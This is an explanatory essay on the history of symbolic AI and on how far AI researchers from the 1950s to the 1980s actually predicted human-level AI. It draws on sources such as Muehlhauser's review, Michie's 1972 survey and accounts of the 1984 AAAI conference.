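# Expectations of Human-Level AI in the 1980s and What They Teach About Timeline Forecasts

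## What was symbolic AI, and what counts as human-level AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence when people do it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its leading laboratories mostly followed one approach, symbolic AI. They wrote programs that used logic and search to manipulate explicit symbols, such as facts and rules. The dominant methods of the period were not based on statistics, according to *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the field's history. Developers of today's language models instead train them on huge amounts of text, and what the models learn is spread across many numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand.

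People often say that AI researchers in the 1980s expected a machine with human abilities within about ten years. Whether they did depends a good deal on what they were building and which of several goals a given prediction was about.

### Solving a problem by search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, two of the field's founders, explained the approach in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their lecture for the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Newell and Simon (1975) treated a problem as a test that recognizes a solution, paired with a generator that produces candidates for the test. Their example was a school equation of the form AX + B = CX + D, such as 5X + 3 = 2X + 15.

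A crude generator would put X = 0, then 1, then 2, and so on into the equation. Here it succeeds on the fifth try, but if the answer were 4.5, it would run through the whole numbers forever. A better generator rearranges the equation and compares it at each step with the form the answer must have, which is X alone on the left and a number on the right.

1. There is an unwanted 2X on the right. Subtract 2X from both sides: 3X + 3 = 15.
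2. There is an unwanted 3 on the left. Subtract 3 from both sides: 3X = 12.
3. There is an unwanted 3 in front of the X. Divide both sides by 3: X = 4.

Each step removes one difference between the program's current state and the goal. Newell and Simon called this technique means-ends analysis. Each step also leaves the solution unchanged, so the program never produces a wrong candidate.

Few problems are of this kind. Usually several continuations look possible at each point, and these form a branching tree. If each position leads to B others and the program looks D steps ahead, the tree grows as B to the power D. Ten choices at each of six steps make a million branches, and two more steps make a hundred million. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters, as Newell and Simon noted, seldom explore more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded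 that a system shows intelligence by how much search it avoids. Grandmasters avoid search by recognizing patterns on the board, and the estimate the two gave was on the order of 50,000 patterns.

### Reasoning with rules

If stored knowledge can replace search, one way to improve a program is to give it a specialist's knowledge. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that insider histories treat this shift from powerful reasoning methods to knowledge representation as the main intellectual change of the late 1960s and 1970s. Its best-known result was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules taken from specialists to one narrow field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to the specialist whenever a chain of rules led to a mistake.

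MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on serious infections. It had about 200 rules at first and eventually about 500. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical rule, for identifying a bacterium, and Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives another, for choosing drugs to treat it. The two rules form a short chain, and MYCIN ran such chains backward, from the goal to the facts. Suppose a laboratory has grown an organism from a patient's blood and the doctor wants a drug recommendation. MYCIN would start with the drug rule, which depends on the organism's identity, and then use the identification rule.

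1. The program needs the organism's identity. A laboratory may already have reported it, so the program prints the question. The doctor types UNKNOWN.
2. The program fetches the rules whose conclusions concern identity. Rule 36 is among them: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to live without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.
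3. The program has none of these three facts, so it prints three more questions. The doctor enters gram-negative and rod without reservation. For anaerobic the doctor adds an 8 in parentheses, meaning fairly sure, and the program stores 0.8.
4. The three conditions together count only as much as the weakest of them, 0.8. Multiplied by the rule's own 0.6, that gives *Bacteroides* a certainty factor of 0.48, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).
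5. Say a second rule also supports *Bacteroides*, with strength 0.5. The program combines two supporting values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), here 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.
6. Rule 60 lists the drugs for *Bacteroides*: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99 each, erythromycin at 0.57, and two weaker choices. If the patient has meningitis, rule 145 strikes out clindamycin and erythromycin, and chloramphenicol heads the list.

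A real consultation took around fifty questions, because the program also had to establish, for example, whether the organism was causing disease or had only contaminated the sample. At any question the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. This let doctors inspect its reasoning and made the program look thoughtful. But in 1975 MYCIN could represent only 65 attributes of patients, cultures, organisms, operations and drugs. Shortliffe, who wrote the original account of the system, said it was dubious to assume that these covered everything clinically relevant.

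R1, also known as XCON, ran its rules in the other direction, forward from the facts. In *R1*, John McDermott (1980) described how it turned a customer's order for a VAX computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into diagrams showing a technician where each part went. The program kept a description of the half-finished configuration in memory. It repeatedly found all the rules whose conditions matched that description and carried out one of them, which changed the description so that other rules matched. For instance, one rule applied when the next part to place was a certain terminal interface and a suitable rack had enough free slots. Its action was to check the panel space. R1 had 772 rules, 480 of them about configuration itself, and applied rules about a thousand times on a typical order of 90 components. It did almost no search because the rules excluded the wrong paths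 at nearly every step.

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and traced the errors to 12 faulty pieces of knowledge. McDermott's team fixed the rules and reran the orders, and R1 configured all of them correctly. Because the orders were the same, this result is better evidence of how easily the rules could be repaired than of how often new errors would occur. But by June 1980 R1 had configured over 500 more orders as part of DEC's regular manufacturing.

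### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Neither program could do anything outside its field. In the same lecture, published in 1976, Newell and Simon made the claim that gave people reason to think programs of this general kind might one day do everything a person can.

Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols and processes that work on them. The symbols are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and the processes create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can designate an object, which lets the system act on the object or behave in a way that depends on it. It can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general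 intelligent action".

"Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized further to show general intelligence. "General intelligent action" means action of the same scope as a human being's, within some limits of speed and complexity.

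A computer is a symbol system, and organizing it further means programming it. So if the sufficiency half of the hypothesis is true, some program would make a large enough computer generally intelligent, and the remaining task is to find that program. The necessity half implies that people are symbol systems too, so researchers can study how people solve problems and copy the method. Newell and Simon had done this when they built their General Problem Solver partly from records of people thinking aloud. The hypothesis doesn't imply a timeline, because it leaves open how large the computer must be, what the program looks like and how hard it is to find.

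Newell and Simon offered the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical generalization, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and allowed that it could be false. Their evidence was the growing range of tasks that symbolic programs could handle, the success of such programs as models in psychology, and the lack of any equally precise rival theory. The lack of a rival looks like the weakest evidence now. Neural networks already existed, and their descendants, today's language models, have acquired broad abilities without anyone supplying the symbols and rules. The fact that neural networks run on ordinary computers doesn't support the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system, because Newell and Simon said explicitly that their hypothesis was about the architecture of intelligent systems, and not only that a universal machine can carry out any computation.

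They also acknowledged that few programs worked at expert level, and that programs that had to see, hear or move about were far below human performance. How a system could set up a suitable description of a new problem for itself was still an open research question. Yet they wrote that no limits to the hypothesis had become apparent, and that the pace so far had depended mainly on the field's modest resources and the labor of building each large system. Anyone who accepted this explanation had some reason to think that more money and more programmers would bring the goal closer.

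### From Dartmouth to the expert systems boom

AI got its name from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which the Rockefeller Foundation paid for. In the 1960s the main funder was ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford and asked for no specific deliverables. The founders made most of their bold predictions in these years. In 1966 a government-sponsored panel reported so unfavorably on machine translation that American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill advised Britain's Science Research Council against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence. That same year, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, Congress barred ARPA from supporting research without a direct military use.

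Many histories say the first AI winter followed. An AI winter is a period when both funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed expectations. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and a second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The Communications of the ACM column denies that the first one happened. Its main evidence is that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the leading American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership is a measure of interest and a poor guide to funding, so the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA grants could still have struggled. But interest plainly did not fall, so by this definition the funding cuts of the 1970s did not amount to a general AI winter.

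The phrase "expert system" came into general use only around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. DEC began using the expert system R1 in 1980, and large firms and new companies rushed to build similar systems while Japan, the United States and European governments started costly national programmes. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a standard textbook's estimate that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The market collapsed soon afterward. Attendance at AI conferences had already peaked in 1986, and it kept falling until about 1999.

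Drew McDermott of Yale used the term "AI winter", modelled on "nuclear winter", at a conference in 1984, before the collapse. (John McDermott, who worked on R1, was on the same panel.) *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed record of the discussion, uses the term for a worst case in which the companies fail, the money disappears and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. Drew McDermott thought this unlikely.

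### What a forecast may be about

A prediction about "AI" from this period can concern a narrow product, human-level AI, or superhuman AI. A narrow product is a program that does one job well enough for someone to use it or pay for it. MYCIN's designers aimed to build one, and R1 was one. Human-level AI is a machine that can do essentially all the intellectual work a person can. Superhuman AI is a machine that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

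Writers of the time had their own terms for the two larger goals. A 1972 survey of computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, asked about systems with intelligence at the "adult human level". Newell and Simon's "general intelligent action" refers to the same goal, since they tied it to the scope of human behavior. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities.

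A program can outperform people and still belong to the first group, because what separates the groups is breadth. John McDermott reported that R1 gave technicians far more detailed information than the human configurers had, but R1 was still only a program for configuring VAX computers. Breadth also affects how people can check a forecast. DEC could give R1 fifty orders and have experts review the output, but no comparable trial existed for "all the intellectual work a person can do". Two people could accept that phrase and still disagree about whether a given machine met it.

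The goals were easy to confuse because promoters already sold expert systems by comparing them with people. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the approach's chief promoter, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a highly capable professional. His claim was limited to decisions in one field, and without that limit it becomes a claim about matching a person.

Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, told the 1984 panel about a conversation in which this had happened. A real estate developer with a doctorate in biology wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems companies, and was surprised when Schank said he didn't much believe in expert systems. The developer thought that you put in everything somebody knows and the system is "just like a person". When Schank said nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer insisted that this was what expert systems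 were. This is one anecdote from a speaker who had come to warn his colleagues about inflated expectations, and the developer may not have been typical. But if he had told his investors that expert systems would be on the market within a year or two, they would have thought he meant human-level AI would arrive by then, which no researcher had told him.

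## What did the founders of AI predict before 1980?

Most of the predictions that people quote to show that AI researchers were overconfident date from 1957 to 1970, well before the expert systems boom. They include a ten-year deadline that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell set for a short list of specific feats, not for human-level AI.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year list

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Newell had written it together, and it appeared in the society's journal as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years:

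- A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

The first prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and Newell had predicted this would happen within ten years, but it took forty. An early candidate for the predicted theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, which a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved in 1996. But the program did not discover the theorem, since a person had posed the problem. The music prediction is hard to date because it depends on which critics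 count. The psychology prediction was partly right, since many psychologists adopted computer models, though not for most of their theories.

None of the four predictions is about human-level AI. A chess champion is a program that does one job well, but its inventors may have seen it as more than that. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected to find the core of human intellectual behavior in great chess playing. Anyone who believed this would have taken a chess champion in 1967 as a sign that human-level AI was close.

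Simon also made a much broader claim in the address. He said that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This describes something close to human-level AI but gives no date. Readers easily confuse this claim with the ten-year predictions. For example, Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the broad claim and then remarks on the extreme changes that Simon and Newell expected within about ten years.

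Colleagues objected at the time, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, who called the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing", as Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. Simon and Newell stood by the ten years in a published reply, saying they wanted to draw the attention of intellectual leaders to developments they thought were "only a decade off".

Simon still defended the four predictions four decades later. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed him to ask for the source of the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon replied that the four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that some people never seem to learn. He didn't explain how he was scoring the predictions, which do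 much better when judged by whether each thing happened than by when it happened.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's generation

In 1960 Simon predicted something close to human-level AI by 1980. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser reproduces the paragraph containing that sentence. In it, Simon discusses which jobs people would still hold twenty years later and argues that comparative advantage would decide. People would keep their greatest advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment; in some problem solving that follows no set procedure; and in services that depend on meeting someone face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was clearly talking about human-level AI.

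The passage doesn't settle the matter, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping ten times as fast as a person and drives an excavator twice as fast. As long as such machines are scarce, a firm gains more by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the excavator to a person. So people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do every job. Simon himself separated what would be possible "technologically" from what would happen "economically". The context shows that he did not expect machines to have taken over all work by 1980, but his technical claim was still about as broad as it sounds, and it was wrong. In 1980 the expert system R1 had just begun configuring computers at DEC and could do nothing else.

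Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

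If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast date falls between 1992 and 1997. The words "few" and "substantially" allow for some exceptions, but not enough to make the prediction correct. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Loebner Prize, a contest that began in 1991, in which judges converse by terminal and try to tell programs from people. One judge, who wrote the article, could always tell after a couple of questions, even though each terminal had one assigned topic.

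### Good's dates for a machine beyond human level

I. J. Good, the mathematician who described the "ultraintelligent machine", predicted dates for superhuman AI or for machines that would quickly lead to it. Muehlhauser found four such predictions.

| Stated in | What Good predicted | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within a century | 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989 |
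| 1962 | A machine that can design a better one, and then an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus ten years |

In the 1962 statement, Good reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would then mostly require spending many times as much money, and a baby Newton would cost only a few percent more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. Good estimated the cost at 10^8.7 dollars, about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

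Good was more careful about the money than about the year. He gave 1978 without a range, as a guess, for what it was worth. The prediction depended almost entirely on the lizard, and his argument gives no reason to think that anyone could build one by a particular time. By 1970, Good had replaced 1978 with a later date. His new range ended in 2004, and nobody had built an ultraintelligent machine by that year either.

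### The quotation in Life magazine

The shortest timeline comes from a Life magazine feature of November 20, 1970, about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would educate itself to genius level, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable.

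If Minsky said this, he expected human-level AI between 1973 and 1978 and superhuman AI almost immediately afterward. He denied saying it. According to histories by McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, both cited by Muehlhauser, he wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out. In an interview published in 1997, he said Darrach had made up the quotation. The later denial is weak evidence on its own, because the forecast had failed by then and he had good reason to disown it. The rebuttal from the time is stronger evidence, though Muehlhauser did not know whether any copy had survived.

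The rest of the article gives good reason to distrust Darrach. He misspelled Shakey's name as "Shaky" throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Crevier says the robot could barely get down a straight corridor, but Darrach wrote that, with the right devices and some basic instructions, it could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth and even decide to lay bridges over crevices.

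Darrach also opened with an eyewitness account in which the robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into several rooms, found a block on a platform, and pushed a ramp over to reach it. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, told McCorduck that nobody had demonstrated anything for Darrach, because the laboratory was changing computer systems during his visit. Raphael added that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He and Minsky both had reputations to protect, but readers can confirm without relying on anyone's memory that the article misspelled the robot's name and got Turing's name wrong.

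The forecast also fits badly with other passages in the same article. Darrach reported that no program could browse through a book and learn from it, and that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year project to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb she didn't have it for lunch. A researcher working on that problem might still have said that a machine would read Shakespeare by 1978, but that would have been much bolder than the forecast Minsky had published under his own name three years earlier.

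Darrach wrote that when he checked the timetable with other researchers, many thought it somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common remark. He named nobody, and he is the only source, so this is weak evidence that some people in the laboratories talked of human-level AI by about 1985. His statement that all of them agreed such a machine was coming is harder to believe, and he also described computer experts who seriously doubted that circuits would ever capture the finer processes of the mind. The article is better evidence of what a mass readership learned about AI in 1970 than of what Minsky thought.

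### What sixty-seven computer scientists expected in 1972

Better evidence of general opinion comes from a small conference on the social implications of AI, held in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Its organizer, Donald Michie, ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. According to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), which draws on the conference archives, Michie handed out a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. It asked, among other things, when machines with roughly the intelligence of adult humans would exist, on a scale from five to fifty years.

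Michie then sent the questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. Michie (1973) published the results as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, and Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed a table of them in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. On human-level AI, the answers were:

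- 27% said twenty years or less.
- 32% said 20 to 50 years.
- 42% said more than 50 years.

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Since 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years, the median answer lies between 20 and 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022. The largest group expected it to take more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a summary of the poll, describes the answers as split roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, so very few people expected human-level AI within ten years.

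The quotation in Life was far outside the range of normal opinion in the survey, and so was Simon's date of 1980, which by then was only eight years away. Minsky's "within a generation" and Good's revised date of about 1994 both fell 20 to 25 years after the survey, near the border between the most optimistic quarter of respondents and the middle group. The two men were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, but many people in the field would have found their dates reasonable.

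Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people he surveyed, and nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. Respondents could also have understood "adult human level" differently. Michie acknowledged this kind of weakness, writing that no objective basis for prediction existed and that he could only record "samples of subjective opinion". By 1972, machine translation had already disappointed researchers. Simon and Minsky's colleagues may have been more hopeful in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when the two made their forecasts, but Muehlhauser knows of no survey from that period.

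Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

In his own article, he said that primitive working models of an integrated system, one that could perceive, plan and learn from its mistakes, seemed not very far off. He called the time needed to raise them to near-human performance "a topic for separate consideration". He also mentioned a ten-year research programme, but its purpose was to prepare for a driverless vehicle that could explore Mars.

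### How selective quotation exaggerates the optimism

Part of the exaggeration comes from what people chose to write down. According to Muehlhauser, the vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction of how soon human-level AI might arrive. People who expect a great event in twenty years have more reason to announce it than people who expect nothing much for fifty, so a collection of published dates will lean toward the optimists even if every quotation in it is accurate.

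Sceptical forecasts from this period are less famous than the optimistic ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. He still expected remarkable advances in symbolic methods over the next ten or twenty years. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an ordinary IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, answered, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a much fuller attack on the field's optimism in 1965.

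Shortening the quotations distorts them further. American Heritage gives Simon's sentence without the discussion of comparative advantage, places it around 1967, and moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. It cuts Minsky's 1967 prediction down to the claim that AI would be "substantially solved" and adds a second remark, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This resembles a line that Life attributed to Minsky in 1970, that computers might decide to keep us as pets if we were lucky. The Life version was a gloomy joke about who would be in control and gave no date, but by the time American Heritage printed it, it had become another ten-year forecast.

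The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop wrote in their proposal that ten people could make "a significant advance" in "one or more" of several problems in one summer, though people sometimes describe the proposal as a promise to solve AI in that time. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed the full text for *AI prediction case study 1* (2013) and found it careful and well organized, but they thought the organizers should have admitted more doubt about which parts would prove hard.

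Published statements could also understate the optimism, because researchers made promises in places that historians seldom quote. Garvey cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers' first promises to ARPA had been much too optimistic. They delivered far less, felt unable to promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. Grant applicants have a reason to exaggerate, though, and Moravec didn't say how many of the promises concerned human-level AI. The early optimism was real, even though some of the quotations used to show it were trimmed. Simon's full passage does give the date 1980, and more than a quarter of the people Michie polled in 1972 expected human-level AI by 1992.

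### McCarthy's five to 500 years

John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organizers, founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. Moravec later wrote that its goal, plausible at the time, was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. If Moravec is right, McCarthy started out at least as hopeful as Simon.

McCarthy had changed his mind by the early 1970s. In a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to define a programme with a good chance of producing it "in a specific time", and that progress in the theory had been "disappointingly slow". Muehlhauser tracked down a 1977 magazine article in which McCarthy called for conceptual breakthroughs. McCarthy said the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. He estimated that it would take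 "five to 500 years", a range he had been using privately since at least 1972.

McCarthy's range is nearly useless as a timeline forecast, because the upper end is a hundred times the lower and nobody could show it to be wrong for centuries. But it follows from his view that researchers hadn't yet identified the discoveries they needed. They couldn't schedule those discoveries, and one stroke of genius might bring the goal within a few years. He still believed the goal could be reached, and he began the same 1973 memo with the claim that machines will ultimately be able to do any intellectual task that humans can, only faster and more reliably.

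Minsky later said he had shared this view all along and remembered McCarthy's range as four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing the view is from 1981.

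## Did researchers in the 1980s expect human-level AI within a decade?

Most researchers in the 1980s probably did not expect human-level AI within a decade. When leading researchers estimated when it would arrive, they gave several decades, a century, or a range so wide that it could hardly turn out wrong. Many people in the field did expect selling expert systems to become a profitable industry within about ten years. One well-known researcher admitted that in 1974 he had hoped to do far more than that in ten years, but he had given up that hope by 1984.

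The evidence comes from a few prominent people and varies in quality. Some is in their own words from the time, some is a journalist's paraphrase, and some is later recollection.

### Three forecasts in two decades

Muehlhauser studied the question for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether to discount current forecasts because earlier ones had been too hopeful. He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions to read them in context. He also had a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI, or something close to it. Contractors had assembled it with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

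He judged that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how badly the early forecasts had failed. The new excitement of the early 1980s seemed to him mainly about expert systems, though he called the evidence mixed.

The collection held only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and one by David Waltz, an AI researcher. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware to predict when machines would match it. Expert systems seem to have had little influence on their forecasts. Waltz's paper and the best-known version of Moravec's forecast both appeared in 1988, two years after attendance at AI conferences had peaked, so they can't have contributed to the optimism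 of the boom.

A count of three is weaker evidence than it seems because 46 of the 65 forecasts came from just three groups: five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by futurists who mostly knew one another in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews one writer conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with different acquaintances might have found a different set. He had come across several suitable forecasts that the collection lacked and suspected there were many more.

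Still, reporters were looking for bold statements. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account of the field at the height of the boom, reports that *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Business Week* and even *Playboy* ran articles on expert systems in the early 1980s. If a prominent researcher had promised human-level AI by 1993, somebody would probably have printed it, and critics would now quote it as often as they quote Simon.

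Muehlhauser also found a recollection by Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, that separates the two goals. Crevier recalled that when he read about expert systems in the early 1980s, broad-based AI "might still be many years away", but programs that captured how experts make decisions in a narrow field suddenly seemed to be on the horizon. He published this in 1993, after the market had collapsed, so hindsight may have sharpened the distinction. But researchers drew the same distinction in print during the boom.

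### What leading researchers told reporters

In 1982 *Fortune* opened an article by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asking whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser, who quotes the article at length, considers the opening a hook, because the rest is about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. The article's author warned of a "first-step fallacy," in which people who get a simple program to work assume they are already on the way to a machine with practical intelligence. Someone who read only the opening could have concluded that researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough.

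Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told the magazine that when money was scarce, researchers had become locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that the new fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, as had happened before. The article's author estimated that computer thought would need quite a few breakthroughs and many more years of work to rise above "the idiot level".

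In 1984, the same writer reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, the Yale researcher who doubted expert systems, argued that these systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical only because computers were cheaper. If they were right, the boom came mostly from falling hardware prices and gave little reason to think that human-level AI was getting close. They thought real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming, and they gave no date for those.

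Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, gave a longer timeline. He told the *Daily News*, for an article of April 1983, that AI was possible "over the next couple of centuries". He meant superhuman AI, computers that could "dwarf human intelligence", so he may have expected human-level AI somewhat earlier. The blogger rbielak kept the clipping and posted its text in *Blast from the past*.

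The article cast Edward Feigenbaum, the chief promoter of expert systems, as Schwartz's opponent. Feigenbaum said that AI would come to dominate computing and that Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year national programme, was an urgent challenge to the United States. But he acknowledged that even a modest extension of expert systems, a program that would replace the knowledge engineer by interviewing a specialist through on-screen questions, would take many years to develop. A machine with human abilities could conduct such an interview, so he is unlikely to have expected human-level AI by 1993.

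### The 1984 conference in Austin

More than three thousand people attended the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, compared with about eight hundred at its first conference in 1980. Two thirds of the 1984 attendees came from outside universities. Johnson described an exhibition hall where one company's brochure read, "We've built a better brain." The association handed out bumper stickers with the slogan "AI: It's for Real." Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for a book about minds and machines, complained that you would think AI "had already been invented" and you only had to choose a machine to run it on.

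John McCarthy, who gave that year's presidential address, seemed unimpressed by this. According to Johnson, he was as certain as ever that people would one day share the planet with an artificial mind, "perhaps decades or a century hence". That wording is Johnson's, and it isn't clear how closely it follows anything McCarthy told him, but McCarthy's own remarks also suggest that he expected a long wait. He said progress had been slower than he'd hoped, "but perhaps not slower than I expected". He thought somebody might have a brilliant idea any day, but that AI was more likely to resemble genetics and might take as long to understand.

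Johnson counted about a century from Mendel's pea experiments to the discovery of the double helix. A century from the Dartmouth workshop would end in 2056. McCarthy did not offer that date, and the comparison was loose, but it is far from a ten-year forecast. It also fits the "five to 500 years" he gave in earlier interviews. According to a magazine article that Muehlhauser found, McCarthy gave the same range for household robots in 1978.

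Minsky told Johnson that his students' best programs were small steps toward a goal that might take "a hundred years of hard work". He said such steps usually came a decade apart. In a tutorial at the conference, he said that people would lose their awe of intelligence once they understood it, some time "in the next ten or a thousand years". These remarks differ sharply from the forecast of three to eight years that *Life* had attributed to him in 1970.

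People with companies to promote had the strongest incentive to promise more. Frederick Hayes-Roth was chief scientist at Teknowledge, an expert systems company that Feigenbaum co-founded. He looked forward to artificial doctors he could telephone and legal advice from terminals that Sears, the department store chain, might put in people's homes. He thought people would find the results magical when they looked back "one hundred years from now", and he was frustrated that progress wasn't faster. Feigenbaum gave Johnson a sales forecast. He cited a research firm's projection that AI software would become a $1.5 billion-a-year business, and calculated that ten companies could then take in $150 million each.

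The closing session was the panel at which Drew McDermott warned of an AI winter. In the transcript he and his colleagues published, nobody gives a date for human-level AI. Schank told the audience that they were there to do science and were "nowhere near the solution". He worried that expectations were too low, meaning that researchers had stopped aiming at intelligence and settled for products. John McDermott, who had built R1, said he thought everyone on the stage and in the audience understood how little progress the field had made and how far it had to go.

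Speakers at the session were likely to be cautious because its subject was inflated expectations. John McDermott's view is useful evidence because he disagreed with the gloomy speakers. He doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their money, and he thought expert systems would keep getting more useful. Yet he too believed that most of the important discoveries were still ahead. A researcher could therefore be hopeful about the industry without expecting human-level AI soon.

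An audience member asked whether AI would become "a commercial success in the next ten to fifteen years" or would need longer, as television and the telephone had. This was the only question in the transcript with a horizon of about a decade, and it was about products. Schank replied that the companies were selling derivatives of AI, meaning ordinary software improved by ideas from the field, and that people shouldn't confuse these with machines that think.

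### Evidence that some researchers had shorter timelines

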